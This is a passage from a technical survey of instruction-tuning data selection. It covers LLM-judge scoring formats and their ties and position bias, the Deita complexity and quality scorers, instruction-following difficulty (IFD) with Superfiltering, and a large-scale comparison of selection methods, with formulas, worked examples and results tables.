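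Judges can also spot an error and score the answer highly anyway, as ChatGPT did with the list of drinks. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which a judge named the key mistake in a student's solution and still gave too many marks.

Giving the judge a reference answer fixes some of this but causes other problems. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), providing the solution resolved 85% of the cases in which models had given too much credit, but it made them mark down more correct answers, typically ones that used different wording or rounding. When the solution was wrong, all five models rejected a correct answer because it did not match. Most instruction-tuning pools have no reference answers apart from the responses the judge is supposed to grade.

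### How many levels a scale really has

The scale is another choice that developers often make without testing. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement varied much more by task. On the 0–5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for open-ended answers from MT-Bench, which are closest to instruction-tuning data.

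A filter has to rank examples as well as agree with people. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, tested this with 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, about four per prompt. Three filter judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano, each scored the whole set in five formats. In three formats the judge saw one response at a time and gave a verdict of accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the "anchored" format it compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the "tournament" format it compared every pair of responses to a prompt.

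A longer scale gave less extra resolution than its length suggests. On the 0–100 scale the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values, and DeepSeek put 99.6% of its scores on multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 65 and 45) accounted for 70% of them. To measure this, Gondara and colleagues calculate an effective number of levels,

$$D_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of responses with score $i$. The sum is the probability that two responses drawn at random have the same score. If a judge used ten scores equally often, the sum would be 0.1 and $D_2$ would be 10. The 0–100 scale came to between 7.0 and 9.9 effective levels, and the 1–5 scale to between 3.3 and 4.2. The longer scale therefore has two to three times the resolution of the shorter one, although it offers twenty times as many values.

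The same formula applies to AlpaGasus. About 57% of Alpaca scored 4.0, so the probability that two randomly chosen examples tie is at least 0.57 squared, or about 0.33. ChatGPT's eleven possible half-point scores therefore separated examples no better than about three equally used scores would.

The table gives the results with DeepSeek as the filter judge. The last column shows how often the response rated highest under each format also had the highest GPT-4 score in UltraFeedback. Choosing at random would do this 35.7% of the time.

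| Format | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score (%) | Agreement with GPT-4's top choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78 | 50.5 |
| 1 to 5 | 4.2 | 60 | 58.2 |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0 | 45 | 60.7 |
| Anchored | 2.7 | 23 | 52.6 |
| Tournament | 13.8 | 5 | 54.4 |

The other two judges produced similar numbers of ties in the single-response formats. When judges could only accept or reject a response, 77% to 78% of prompts had a tie for the top score under every judge.

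### How ties turn selection into chance

Suppose a prompt has three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose real quality is 9, 6 and 2, and the developer wants to keep one. A judge that can only accept or reject will reasonably accept $a$ and $b$ and reject $c$. The developer then has to pick between $a$ and $b$ at random, which selects the best response only half the time and gives an average quality of 7.5. Picking at random from all three would average 5.7. If the judge instead rated them 5, 4 and 1, the developer would pick $a$ every time, for an average of 9.

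A common statistic can hide the loss. Kendall's $\tau$ takes the number of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, subtracts the number it puts in the wrong order, and divides by a count of pairs. In the example, the judge orders $a$ above $c$ and $b$ above $c$ correctly, and ties $a$ with $b$. The version called $\tau_a$ divides by all three pairs, while $\tau_b$ reduces the divisor to allow for ties:

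$$\tau_a = \frac{2}{3}\approx 0.67, \qquad \tau_b = \frac{2}{\sqrt{(3-1)\times 3}}\approx 0.82.$$

The accept-or-reject format was the best of the five under two of the three judges when measured by $\tau_b$, but it was the worst under DeepSeek and Qwen when measured by either $\tau_a$ or agreement with GPT-4's top choice. A developer who compared formats using $\tau_b$ could therefore easily pick the one that leaves the most to chance.

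When a judge gives unequal answers the same score, its scores also conflict with its pairwise verdicts. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that this kind of conflict occurred in 23.3% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B, which they attribute mainly to such ties on a five-point scale. Using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, instead of taking only its final score, reduced the rate to 14.9%.

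But a tie is sometimes the right verdict, and forcing a judge to choose then lets style influence the result. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of answers that followed their instructions equally well. The judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. In a second test, the answer a judge had liked less was rewritten to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the preferences based on separate scores. A finer scale is therefore an improvement only if the extra distinctions reflect quality. Random tie-breaking wastes some of the judge's knowledge, but it doesn't favor any style.

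### Slot bias in comparisons

The order of the responses can sway a filter judge's comparisons just as it sways an evaluation judge's. Gondara and colleagues separated this slot bias from real preference by running 500 anchored comparisons per judge in both orders. The judge's verdict was a number from +2 (the response in slot A is much better) to −2 (the one in slot B is much better). If $q$ is the judge's preference for the candidate and $b$ its preference for slot A, then

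$$v_{\text{candidate in A}} = q + b, \qquad v_{\text{candidate in B}} = -q + b.$$

The bias $b$ is half the sum of the two verdicts, and $q$ is half their difference. The average $b$ was −0.33 for DeepSeek and Qwen, a mild lean towards slot B, and +0.89 for Nemotron, a strong lean towards slot A. With a bias of +0.89, a candidate that Nemotron rated slightly below the anchor ($q=-0.5$) would still score +0.39 if it appeared only in slot A.

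A simpler check supported the same conclusion. The anchor was one of the candidates, so each judge compared 4,000 responses with exact copies. DeepSeek called 95.8% of these pairs ties and Qwen 99.6%, but Nemotron only 42.3%.

The bias affected which responses were selected, because the tournament always put the earlier-listed response in slot A. When a prompt had four responses, DeepSeek chose the last one listed 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first one 67.5% of the time, against 25% if position had no effect. This probably explains part of why the tournament agreed less with GPT-4's choices than the 0–100 scale did, despite having far fewer ties. The usual remedy, judging each pair in both orders, would cancel the bias but require twice as many judge calls.

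### From formats to students

Gondara and colleagues then trained students on responses selected using DeepSeek's scores. For each format, they kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt, breaking ties at random, and then selected the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those responses. They also trained students on random selections, on the longest responses, and on the full set. They ran each condition three times, producing 66 students, all starting from Qwen3-4B.

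The selected data differed greatly between formats. On average, the subsets from two formats shared 2% of their combined examples at the 10% level, 6% at 25% and 15% at 50%. Two random selections made the same way would share about 1%, 3% and 7%, so the overlap was only about twice what chance would give.

Each student answered 300 new prompts. Four evaluation judges compared each answer, in both orders, with the response GPT-4 had rated highest. A win in both orders counted as 1, a loss in both as 0, and anything else as 0.5. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the students trained on the 50% selections outscored the random baseline.

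| Format | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | 2.6 |
| 1 to 5 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| 0 to 100 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Anchored | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| Tournament | 6.4 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

Every difference was positive. For the 1–5, 0–100 and anchored formats, the gain was statistically significant under all four judges. At the 25% level, the 1–5 and 0–100 formats significantly beat random selection under three of the four judges. The gains were about as large under Grok as under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so they don't seem to depend on the evaluation judge being related to the filter judge.

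Length and layout explain little of the gain. The students trained on judge-selected data wrote answers about as long as the random baseline's, with slightly more markdown (headings, lists and bold text). When Gondara and colleagues adjusted for both, every difference from random selection changed by less than 2 percentage points. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that training on judge-selected data merely leads students to write the long, tidy answers an evaluation judge rewards. But they did not adjust for a confident tone, and only language models judged the results. They describe the adjustment as a sensitivity check because it conditions on features of the students' own answers, which the training data may have changed.

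No format significantly outperformed another under more than one evaluation judge, so the results don't establish a reliable order. Accept or reject scored below the 1–5 scale in all 12 comparisons (four judges at three selection levels) and below the 0–100 scale in 11 of 12, but nearly all of those differences were not significant. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 to 5 points, so finer scales may still have a modest advantage.

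The amount of data also mattered little. Students trained on the best 400 examples did at least as well as those trained on all 15,406 in 18 of 20 comparisons, although only two of the differences were significant. Students trained on 400 random examples came within 2 points of those trained on the full set. Selection seems to have helped mainly by avoiding the weaker responses, which many different subsets could do. Avoiding them is easier with UltraFeedback than with Alpaca, because UltraFeedback has several responses to each prompt, from models of varying ability. Alpaca has one response per instruction, which the filter can only keep or drop.

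The results come from one pool, one student model and one language. DeepSeek made all the selections for training, so the experiment does not show whether a judge as erratic as Nemotron would have produced worse students. The reference scores came from GPT-4, not people, and the experiment did not train a student on GPT-4's top choices to test whether closer agreement with those scores would have helped. The judges always gave their most likely verdict. Averaging over probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, would break many of the ties. For ordinary use, Gondara and colleagues recommend a 1–5 or 0–100 scale over accept or reject, and swapping the order of responses whenever a judge compares them.

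## Training a scorer from judge rankings: Deita

A judge that grades examples one at a time gives many of them the same score, and having ChatGPT grade hundreds of thousands of examples is expensive. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2023) introduced Deita (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment) to address both problems. ChatGPT compares and scores several versions of the same example side by side, and a smaller model trained on those scores then grades the whole pool.

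### From separate grades to rankings

In one example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction asks for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. ChatGPT gave each of four different answers 4.5 out of 5 when it graded them separately, but gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it ranked and scored them together.

To produce training data for the scorers, Liu and colleagues took 2,000 random examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrote each instruction five times in a row, using prompts from *WizardLM* to make it harder each time. Each rewrite added a constraint, deepened the question, replaced general concepts with specific ones or required more steps of reasoning. ChatGPT then scored the complexity of all six versions, including the original, in a single prompt. The scores ran from 1 to 5, with a 6 for any instruction too complex for ChatGPT to answer. Liu and colleagues then trained LLaMA-7B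 to predict the score from the instruction alone.

Deita built a second scorer, for response quality, in the same way. The instruction stayed fixed while ChatGPT rewrote the response over five rounds, then ranked and scored the six versions. Deita then trained a second copy of LLaMA-7B to predict the score from the instruction and response together. In total, ChatGPT scored about 12,000 instructions and 12,000 responses, and these numbers do not grow with the size of the data pool.

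Liu and colleagues score a multi-turn conversation by adding up the scores of its turns. This favours long conversations whatever the scorer has learned. For example, a conversation of ten turns that score 2 each outranks one of three turns that score 5 each.

### Where style can enter

Deita prompts ChatGPT to rewrite responses to be more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. The prompts also warn against verbosity, but they let each rewrite add 10 to 20 words, so five rounds can add 50 to 100 words, enough to double or triple an average Alpaca response. No rewrite is meant to add or remove a factual error. A scorer trained on these sequences could therefore do well by learning that more elaborate answers are better, without learning much about correctness. This is an inference from how the training data was made, but the printed cases support it.

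In the book example, the answers grow from 28 words to about 120 but still name only one book. The added text mostly praises the book as a valuable resource, and the two highest-scoring versions drop the first half of its title. ChatGPT graded each answer separately for accuracy and gave all four 4.5, which may have been reasonable, since the extra sentences made the answer no more accurate. For another instruction, which asks for three new lines for a poem, the top-scoring version has nine.

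The complexity scores show a similar pattern. One instruction asks for a birthday message for someone who loves a particular kind of animal, "such as dogs, cats, birds, or reptiles". The next version shown asks for much the same thing but calls the animals "canines, felines, avians, or cold-blooded creatures", and it scores 4 where the earlier version scored 2. When the two were graded separately, the reworded version scored lower, with 7 out of 10 compared to 8.

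In *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*, the paper behind LASER, Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) plotted Deita's complexity scores against the length of the instruction, not the response, and found a strong correlation. They argue that length should usually have little to do with difficulty, but note that the correlation does not prove the scorer relies on length.

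For responses, the evidence points the other way. *Boosting LLM via Learning from Data Iteratively and Selectively* (Jia, Ren et al., 2024) compared the examples that different methods selected from Alpaca. Deita's selections had the shortest responses of any method tested, and shorter ones than the pool as a whole. However, Deita selects for complexity as well as quality, and many of Alpaca's more complex instructions may have short answers. The quality scorer could still prefer the longer of two answers to the same instruction. Neither measurement isolates that scorer, so whether it has a length preference remains open.

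### The selection rule

Deita multiplies each example's complexity score $c$ by its quality score $q$ and sorts the pool by the product. It then goes down the list, adding an example only if it is not too similar to one already kept, and stops when it has the required number. It measures similarity by representing each example as a vector taken from LLaMA-13B and comparing it with its nearest neighbour among the kept examples, using a threshold of 0.9.

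The paper calls this measure a distance $d$ and adds an example when $d < 0.9$. If $d$ were a distance, that rule would admit near-duplicates and reject the most unusual examples. The rule makes sense only if $d$ is a similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Under that reading, it selects three of the four examples in the invented pool below.

| Example | $c$ | $q$ | $c \times q$ | Similarity to nearest kept example | Decision |
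|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a week's meals on $60 | 5 | 5 | 25 | none kept yet | keep |
| Plan a week's meals on $70 | 5 | 4 | 20 | 0.96 | skip |
| Find the bug in a sorting function | 3 | 5 | 15 | 0.42 | keep |
| Write a limerick about rain | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.35 | keep |

If distance were calculated as 1 minus the similarity in the second-to-last column, the second meal plan would be only 0.04 from the first. Taken literally, the rule would keep both meal plans and the sorting problem, then stop before reaching the limerick.

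Multiplying the scores also puts simple questions at a disadvantage. A perfect answer to an instruction of complexity 1 scores 6, while a poor answer of quality 2 scores 8 if the instruction's complexity is 4. If the pool has enough complex instructions, the selected data may include no short factual questions, however good their answers are.

Liu and colleagues tested the similarity filter on its own, using examples whose combined scores were close to the pool's average. Compared with random selection, it raised the student's MT-Bench score from 5.82 to 6.17 in one pool and from 4.34 to 4.68 in another. But removing near-duplicates does not guarantee a balanced mix of tasks. When Mirza and colleagues built a pool dominated by two types of task, Deita's selection made the imbalance worse.

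### Comparing the scores one at a time

Liu and colleagues tested each score on two pools. The stronger pool had about 300,000 examples from ShareGPT, UltraChat and WizardLM. The weaker one had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly, OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers) and FLAN (a collection of conventional language tasks). In every condition they selected 6,000 examples, trained LLaMA-13B on them and had GPT-4 grade the resulting model on MT-Bench.

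To save money, they used a random 50,000 examples from each pool for the methods that need ChatGPT to grade every example. The table marks these methods with "50K" and includes Deita's scorers under the same restriction.

| Score used for selection | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| None (random) | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| **Response quality** | | |
| Response length | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Direct ChatGPT score, 50K | 5.61 | 4.44 |
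| Deita quality, 50K | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Deita quality | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| **Instruction complexity** | | |
| Instruction length | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Perplexity of the response | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Number of topic and intent tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Direct ChatGPT score, 50K | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Deita complexity, 50K | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Deita complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |

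Direct scoring, which rates quality with an accuracy prompt like AlpaGasus's, did worse than random selection in all four comparisons. The smaller pool does not explain this, because 6,000 random examples from a random 50,000 are still a random sample of the full pool. Deita's scorers beat direct scoring under the same restriction every time, which is good evidence that ranking versions side by side produced more useful scores.

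The scorers' advantage over random selection is less consistent. With 50,000 examples from the stronger pool, the quality scorer only matched random selection and the complexity scorer fell slightly below it. Both did better with the full pool of 300,000, perhaps because choosing 6,000 examples then meant keeping only 2% of the pool instead of 12%.

The comparison with response length most weakens the case for Deita's quality scorer. In the weaker pool, selecting the longest responses scored 5.65 and the quality scorer 5.67, a gap of about three points in total across 160 graded answers. In the stronger pool the scorer led by 0.25, so there it probably detected something that length alone did not. But GPT-4 graded the models trained on both selections, and its own preferences may explain part of the success of long responses.

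Perplexity and IFD both did badly in the weaker pool. Perplexity measures how unlikely a response is under a model, and Liu and colleagues found that the examples with the highest perplexity usually had very short responses. IFD, which the next section explains, also uses a model's loss. It slightly beat random selection in the stronger pool, but in the weaker pool it scored 2.46, less than half the score of random selection.

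### The final models

For the final models, Liu and colleagues combined both scorers with the similarity filter to select 6,000 or 10,000 examples from the stronger pool. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on these examples and compared them with models fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples. The last column averages scores on four tests with fixed answers: MMLU, ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

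| Pretrained model | Examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | Fixed-answer average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-13B | 10,000 random | 6.03 | 71.52 | 60.14 |
| LLaMA-1-13B | 6,000 Deita | 6.46 | 77.08 | not reported |
| LLaMA-1-13B | 10,000 Deita | 6.60 | 78.01 | 64.27 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10,000 random | 5.78 | 65.19 | 61.32 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 6,000 Deita | 6.65 | 80.75 | not reported |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 10,000 Deita | 6.79 | 81.09 | 62.71 |
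| Mistral-7B | 10,000 random | 5.89 | 56.90 | 61.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 6,000 Deita | 7.22 | 80.78 | 64.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 Deita | 7.32 | 81.67 | not reported |

GPT-4 is the judge for both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, and this version of AlpacaEval predates the correction for length. These two tests also show the most striking gains. Mistral-7B scored more than 20 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval when trained on 6,000 selected examples than on 10,000 random ones, but only about 3 points higher on the fixed-answer tests. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the Mistral students' success on MT-Bench to coding, maths and reasoning, which would be harder to explain by style alone, although GPT-4 graded those answers too.

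The fixed-answer averages improved for all three models, but unevenly. Most of LLaMA-1's gain came from MMLU, which rose from 47.35% to 60.60%. The 60.60% looks odd, since the Deita student based on the newer LLaMA-2 reached only 55.33%. For LLaMA-2, a gain of nearly 10 points on TruthfulQA outweighed losses on ARC and HellaSwag, while MMLU barely changed. The result is clearest for Mistral-7B, which improved on all four tests despite having fewer training examples.

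Liu and colleagues also compared training sets of different sizes. With only 3,000 selected examples, the student did about as well on MT-Bench as one trained on all 300,000. Scores rose as they added more selected examples, then fell. They concluded that even a good pool contains a limited number of examples worth training on.

The human evaluation used 100 of LIMA's test prompts and the LLaMA-1 student trained on 6,000 examples. Liu and colleagues first tried crowd workers but found their judgments inconsistent, so four fellow researchers judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the Deita student to one trained on 6,000 random examples on 34 prompts, preferred the random student on 23 and called 43 a tie, a winning score of 1.11. Liu and colleagues call this a significant advantage, but with so few prompts a gap that size could be chance. Against Vicuna-13B,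 which was trained on 125,000 examples, the Deita student won on 12 prompts, tied on 77 and lost on 11. This supports the claim that Deita needs far less data, although with so many ties the comparison gives little evidence about smaller differences.

### Later comparisons with length

Jia and colleagues retested Deita on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, using four pools. Each method selected 5% of each pool, and every student trained for the same number of steps. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding that do not rely on a judge's preference.

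| Pool | Full pool | Deita | Longest responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 47.41 | 53.49 | 57.84 |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 responses | 53.61 | 57.42 | 59.97 |
| WizardLM | 56.61 | 59.03 | 59.75 |
| Dolly | 55.81 | 55.06 | 59.14 |

Deita beat the full pool on three of the four, but choosing the longest responses beat Deita on all four. There was no random baseline, but Deita and the length rule selected the same number of examples. Their comparison also means that a judge's preference for long answers cannot fully explain why selecting by length works well.

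Longer responses may contain more to learn from. *OpenDataArena* (2025), which trained models on more than 120 datasets, found a rank correlation of 0.81 between a dataset's average response length and maths performance. The longest of these responses spell out thousands of tokens of reasoning. For code, the correlation was −0.29. Judge-rated instruction complexity had little relationship with overall performance. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) found that, of four properties of individual examples, the ratio of response length to prompt length most reliably predicted how useful an example was for training. A filter that favours complicated instructions does not necessarily favour a high ratio, which may be part of why Deita did worse than selecting the longest responses in Jia and colleagues' tests.

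## Scoring difficulty from a model's own loss: instruction-following difficulty

AlpaGasus and Deita both start from ChatGPT's judgments of examples. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, instead scored each example by how well a model predicts its response. They called this score instruction-following difficulty (IFD). IFD is a useful comparison with judge-based selection because it uses no judge, so any leaning towards long or chatty answers in the data it selects must have some other cause.

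### Deriving the score

The starting point is the average loss $L(x,y)$ on a response $y$ given its instruction $x$, the same quantity that instruction tuning lowers. A high loss could mean that the model struggles to follow the instruction, but it could also mean that the response contains unusual words. A poem is hard to predict whatever the request was. Li and colleagues therefore run the model a second time on the response alone:

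$$L(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The score is the ratio of the two losses:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = \frac{L(x,y)}{L(y)}.$$

A low score means the instruction made the response much easier to predict. A score near 1 means the instruction made almost no difference, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model hasn't yet learned to follow such an instruction. They keep the examples with the highest scores below 1. They discard those above 1, where the instruction makes the response harder to predict, because they assume the instruction and response don't match.

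An untuned model may handle instructions badly in general, so the method first trains it briefly. Li and colleagues grouped the pool's instructions into 100 clusters, took 10 examples from each, and trained the model on these 1,000 for one pass. They used the resulting model to score the whole pool, then returned to the original pretrained model and trained it on the highest-scoring examples.

A practice set of 1,000 randomly chosen examples worked about as well as 1,000 chosen by clustering, and 300 examples were enough. Too much practice made the scores less useful. When Li and colleagues computed the scores with a fully trained Alpaca model, the resulting students were no better than one trained on all of Alpaca.

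### Why short factual answers score low

Suppose the instruction in one example is to name the capital of Australia, and the response is "Canberra", which takes two tokens. In another, the instruction is to write a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the response has 300 tokens. The losses below are invented.

| | "Canberra" | Lighthouse story |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 | 300 |
| Average loss, response alone | 5.00 | 2.40 |
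| Average loss, given the instruction | 0.20 | 2.17 |
| IFD | 0.04 | 0.90 |

Without the question, "Canberra" could be any word at all. With it, the answer is nearly certain. The story's instruction actually removes more loss in total, 69 units compared with 9.6, but the story had 720 units to begin with and the city name only 10. Since the two averages cover the same tokens, the score can be rewritten as

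$$\mathrm{IFD}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y)}{-\log p(y)}.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the total loss that the instruction removes, and the denominator is the total loss without the instruction. An instruction usually helps most near the start of a response. Once the story has mentioned the keeper and the lamp, the model can predict much of the rest from the story itself. In a long open-ended response, the numerator therefore levels off while the denominator grows with every token, so the fraction shrinks and the difficulty score drifts towards 1.

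In one real example from Li and colleagues, the answer "Frustration", naming the emotion in a tweet, has a loss of 6.593 alone and 0.601 with the instruction, for an IFD of 0.091. In another, the loss for a paragraph describing the coronavirus falls only from 0.761 to 0.696, for an IFD of 0.914. They consider the method's treatment of very short answers a strength.

Besides length, the score depends on how largely the input determines the response, so editing, classification and extraction tasks all tend to score low. A fairly long report summarising a conversation about car maintenance scores 0.359, because the instruction includes the conversation and the report repeats much of it. The opening line of *Pride and Prejudice* scores 0.053 when the instruction asks for a famous quote from the book.

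The score also doesn't measure whether the response is correct. If the Australian example wrongly answered "Sydney", the question would still help the model predict a city, but less than it helps with "Canberra". Suppose the loss for "Sydney" is 2.0 with the instruction and 5.0 without it. The wrong answer then scores 0.40, ten times the score of the right one, and the cutoff at 1 does not remove it. So among short factual answers, a high IFD may partly indicate an error.

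### The original results

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on the top 5% of Alpaca, about 2,600 examples, and compared it with the official Alpaca model on roughly 1,000 instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 rated the model trained on the selected examples higher overall. In a human study on 100 of the instructions, the majority vote of three participants gave that model 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses.

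They repeated the experiment with the top 10% of a WizardLM pool, after removing its refusals. GPT-4 again preferred the smaller set, but the human vote was closer, with 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses, a six-vote margin that could easily be chance.

| Student | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 42.65 | 76.91 | 41.73 | 39.55 | 26.46 |
| Alpaca, top 5% by IFD | 53.92 | 79.49 | 36.51 | 38.33 | 34.74 |
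| Alpaca, random 5% | 53.52 | 79.33 | 32.90 | 36.67 | not reported |
| All of WizardLM | 53.07 | 77.44 | 37.75 | 42.90 | 61.99 |
| WizardLM, top 10% by IFD | 52.90 | 78.95 | 33.08 | 41.41 | 61.44 |

On Alpaca, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by about eight points while MMLU fell by about five. The smaller amount of data is a more likely cause of the MMLU drop than IFD, because the student trained on a random 5% scored even lower. That student also made nearly all of the large gain on ARC, so little of that gain is due to IFD. With newer pretrained models, the MMLU results were mixed. Training on the top 5% of Alpaca lowered LLaMA-2-7B's score by about three points and raised LLaMA-2-13B's by about one and a half. AlpacaEval improved for both.

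A student trained on the selected tenth of WizardLM nearly matched one trained on the full pool on AlpacaEval, but scored almost five points lower on MMLU. This is stronger evidence that selection saves data than that it improves the student.

A student trained on the 5% of Alpaca examples with the lowest IFD averaged 50.77 on the four fixed-answer tests. A student trained on randomly chosen examples averaged about the same, 50.61, and one trained on the top 5% averaged slightly more, 52.06. But when people compared the bottom-5% student's answers with the top-5% student's, the bottom-5% student won 5 times and lost 87. Selecting by IFD therefore changed how the student answered requests much more than it changed its test scores.

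### Superfiltering and perplexity

*Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 7-billion-parameter scoring model with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and skipped the practice stage. Scoring Alpaca took 8 minutes instead of 161.

GPT-2's ranking of Alpaca had a correlation of 0.679 with LLaMA-2-7B's, which is high for such a small model. But selection depends on the top of the ranking, where the two agreed less, and their top 5% selections overlapped by only 28%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, students trained on GPT-2's selections still beat the one trained on all of Alpaca, with winning scores of 1.10 to 1.19. Students trained on random selections scored 0.94 to 0.98, and those trained on selections by LLaMA-2-7B, the model to be trained, scored 1.29 to 1.33.

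In human comparisons, the student trained on the 5% of Alpaca that GPT-2 scored highest beat the student trained on the full dataset by 50 wins to 32. The lead shrank to 49 wins to 46 on a version of Alpaca with responses written by GPT-4, where there were fewer bad responses to filter out.

*Superfiltering* also changed the formula, without drawing attention to the fact. It divides perplexities instead of losses. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the new score is

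$$\frac{\exp L(x,y)}{\exp L(y)} = \exp\big(L(x,y)-L(y)\big),$$

which depends on the difference between the two losses and not on their ratio. The two versions can rank examples quite differently. In the 2023 paper, a poem has a loss of 3.970 alone and 3.337 with its instruction. Dividing the losses gives 0.84 (the paper prints 0.928), which is close to the coronavirus paragraph's 0.91. The perplexity version gives the poem 0.53 and the paragraph 0.94. It therefore favours text that was easy to predict in the first place, and two developers who both report using IFD may have selected different data.

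Selecting by perplexity alone works much worse. Training on the 5% of Alpaca with the highest perplexity under GPT-2 gave a winning score of 0.261, which means the student lost on about 74 more prompts in every 100 than it won. Liu and colleagues had found that high-perplexity examples usually have very short responses. The first few tokens of any response are the hardest to predict, and a short response has few easier tokens after them to lower the average.

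### A test on millions of examples

Most selection studies choose a few thousand examples from a pool of about a hundred thousand. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used a pool of 5.8 million examples and a random 200,000 of them. The full pool contains the examples considered for TÜLU 2, an open instruction-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI. About 71% of it is Open Orca, a collection of GPT-written answers to conventional language tasks, 23% is FLAN, and less than 2% is ShareGPT.

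They compared nine methods. Two were random: one sampled the pool as it stood and the other drew equally from each source. Two selected examples by perplexity, taking either the highest values or the middle of the range. The fifth was IFD. The sixth, LESS, uses gradients to estimate how much each training example would help with a set of target examples. Two more used off-the-shelf embedding models to find training examples similar to the targets, and the last, RDS+, was their own variant of representation-based similarity. None of the nine asks a judge to grade quality, so the study does not test AlpaGasus or Deita.

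RDS+ represents each example by the internal activations of the model that the developer plans to train. If $h_i$ is the last layer's activation at token $i$ of an example with $n$ tokens, the representation is a weighted average that gives later tokens more weight, since they have more of the text before them:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{i}{1+2+\dots+n}.$$

The developer supplies target examples of the task, from 8 for school maths to 500 for reading comprehension. RDS+ measures the cosine similarity between every target and every example in the pool. It then cycles through the targets, adding the most similar example still available for each one, until the set is full. When there are several tasks, it cycles through them in the same way.

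Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples with each method, trained Llama-2-7B on each selection, and tested the resulting models on seven tasks. The table shows results for four of the tasks and the average over all seven, for selections from the pool of 200,000. In SQuAD, the model has to give a short answer from a Wikipedia passage.

| Selection method | MMLU | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of seven |
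|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.8 | 17.2 | 83.5 | 18.4 | 40.9 |
| Random, balanced by source | 45.4 | 16.6 | 80.6 | 33.2 | 42.2 |
| Highest perplexity | 46.4 | 9.9 | 77.6 | 4.3 | 34.2 |
| Middle perplexity | 46.9 | 15.5 | 81.6 | 12.9 | 39.4 |
| IFD | 42.6 | 17.5 | 57.9 | 45.9 | 38.7 |
| LESS | 46.7 | 21.5 | 84.7 | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| Embedding model (GTR) | 47.1 | 20.2 | 88.3 | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Embedding model (NV) | 46.9 | 19.9 | 88.3 | 24.0 | 42.7 |
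| RDS+ | 47.0 | 20.9 | 88.2 | 42.3 | 46.4 |

IFD had the best AlpacaEval score and by far the worst SQuAD score. It also came last on MMLU and on TydiQA, a multilingual reading comprehension test, where it scored 38.7 and random selection scored 52.7. On average, it did worse than random selection.

The split widened with more data, when Ivison and colleagues selected 326,000 examples from the full pool to serve all seven tasks at once. The model trained on the IFD selection reached 57.4 on AlpacaEval but fell to 17.0 on SQuAD. The model trained on a balanced random selection scored 43.2 on AlpacaEval and 87.9 on SQuAD.

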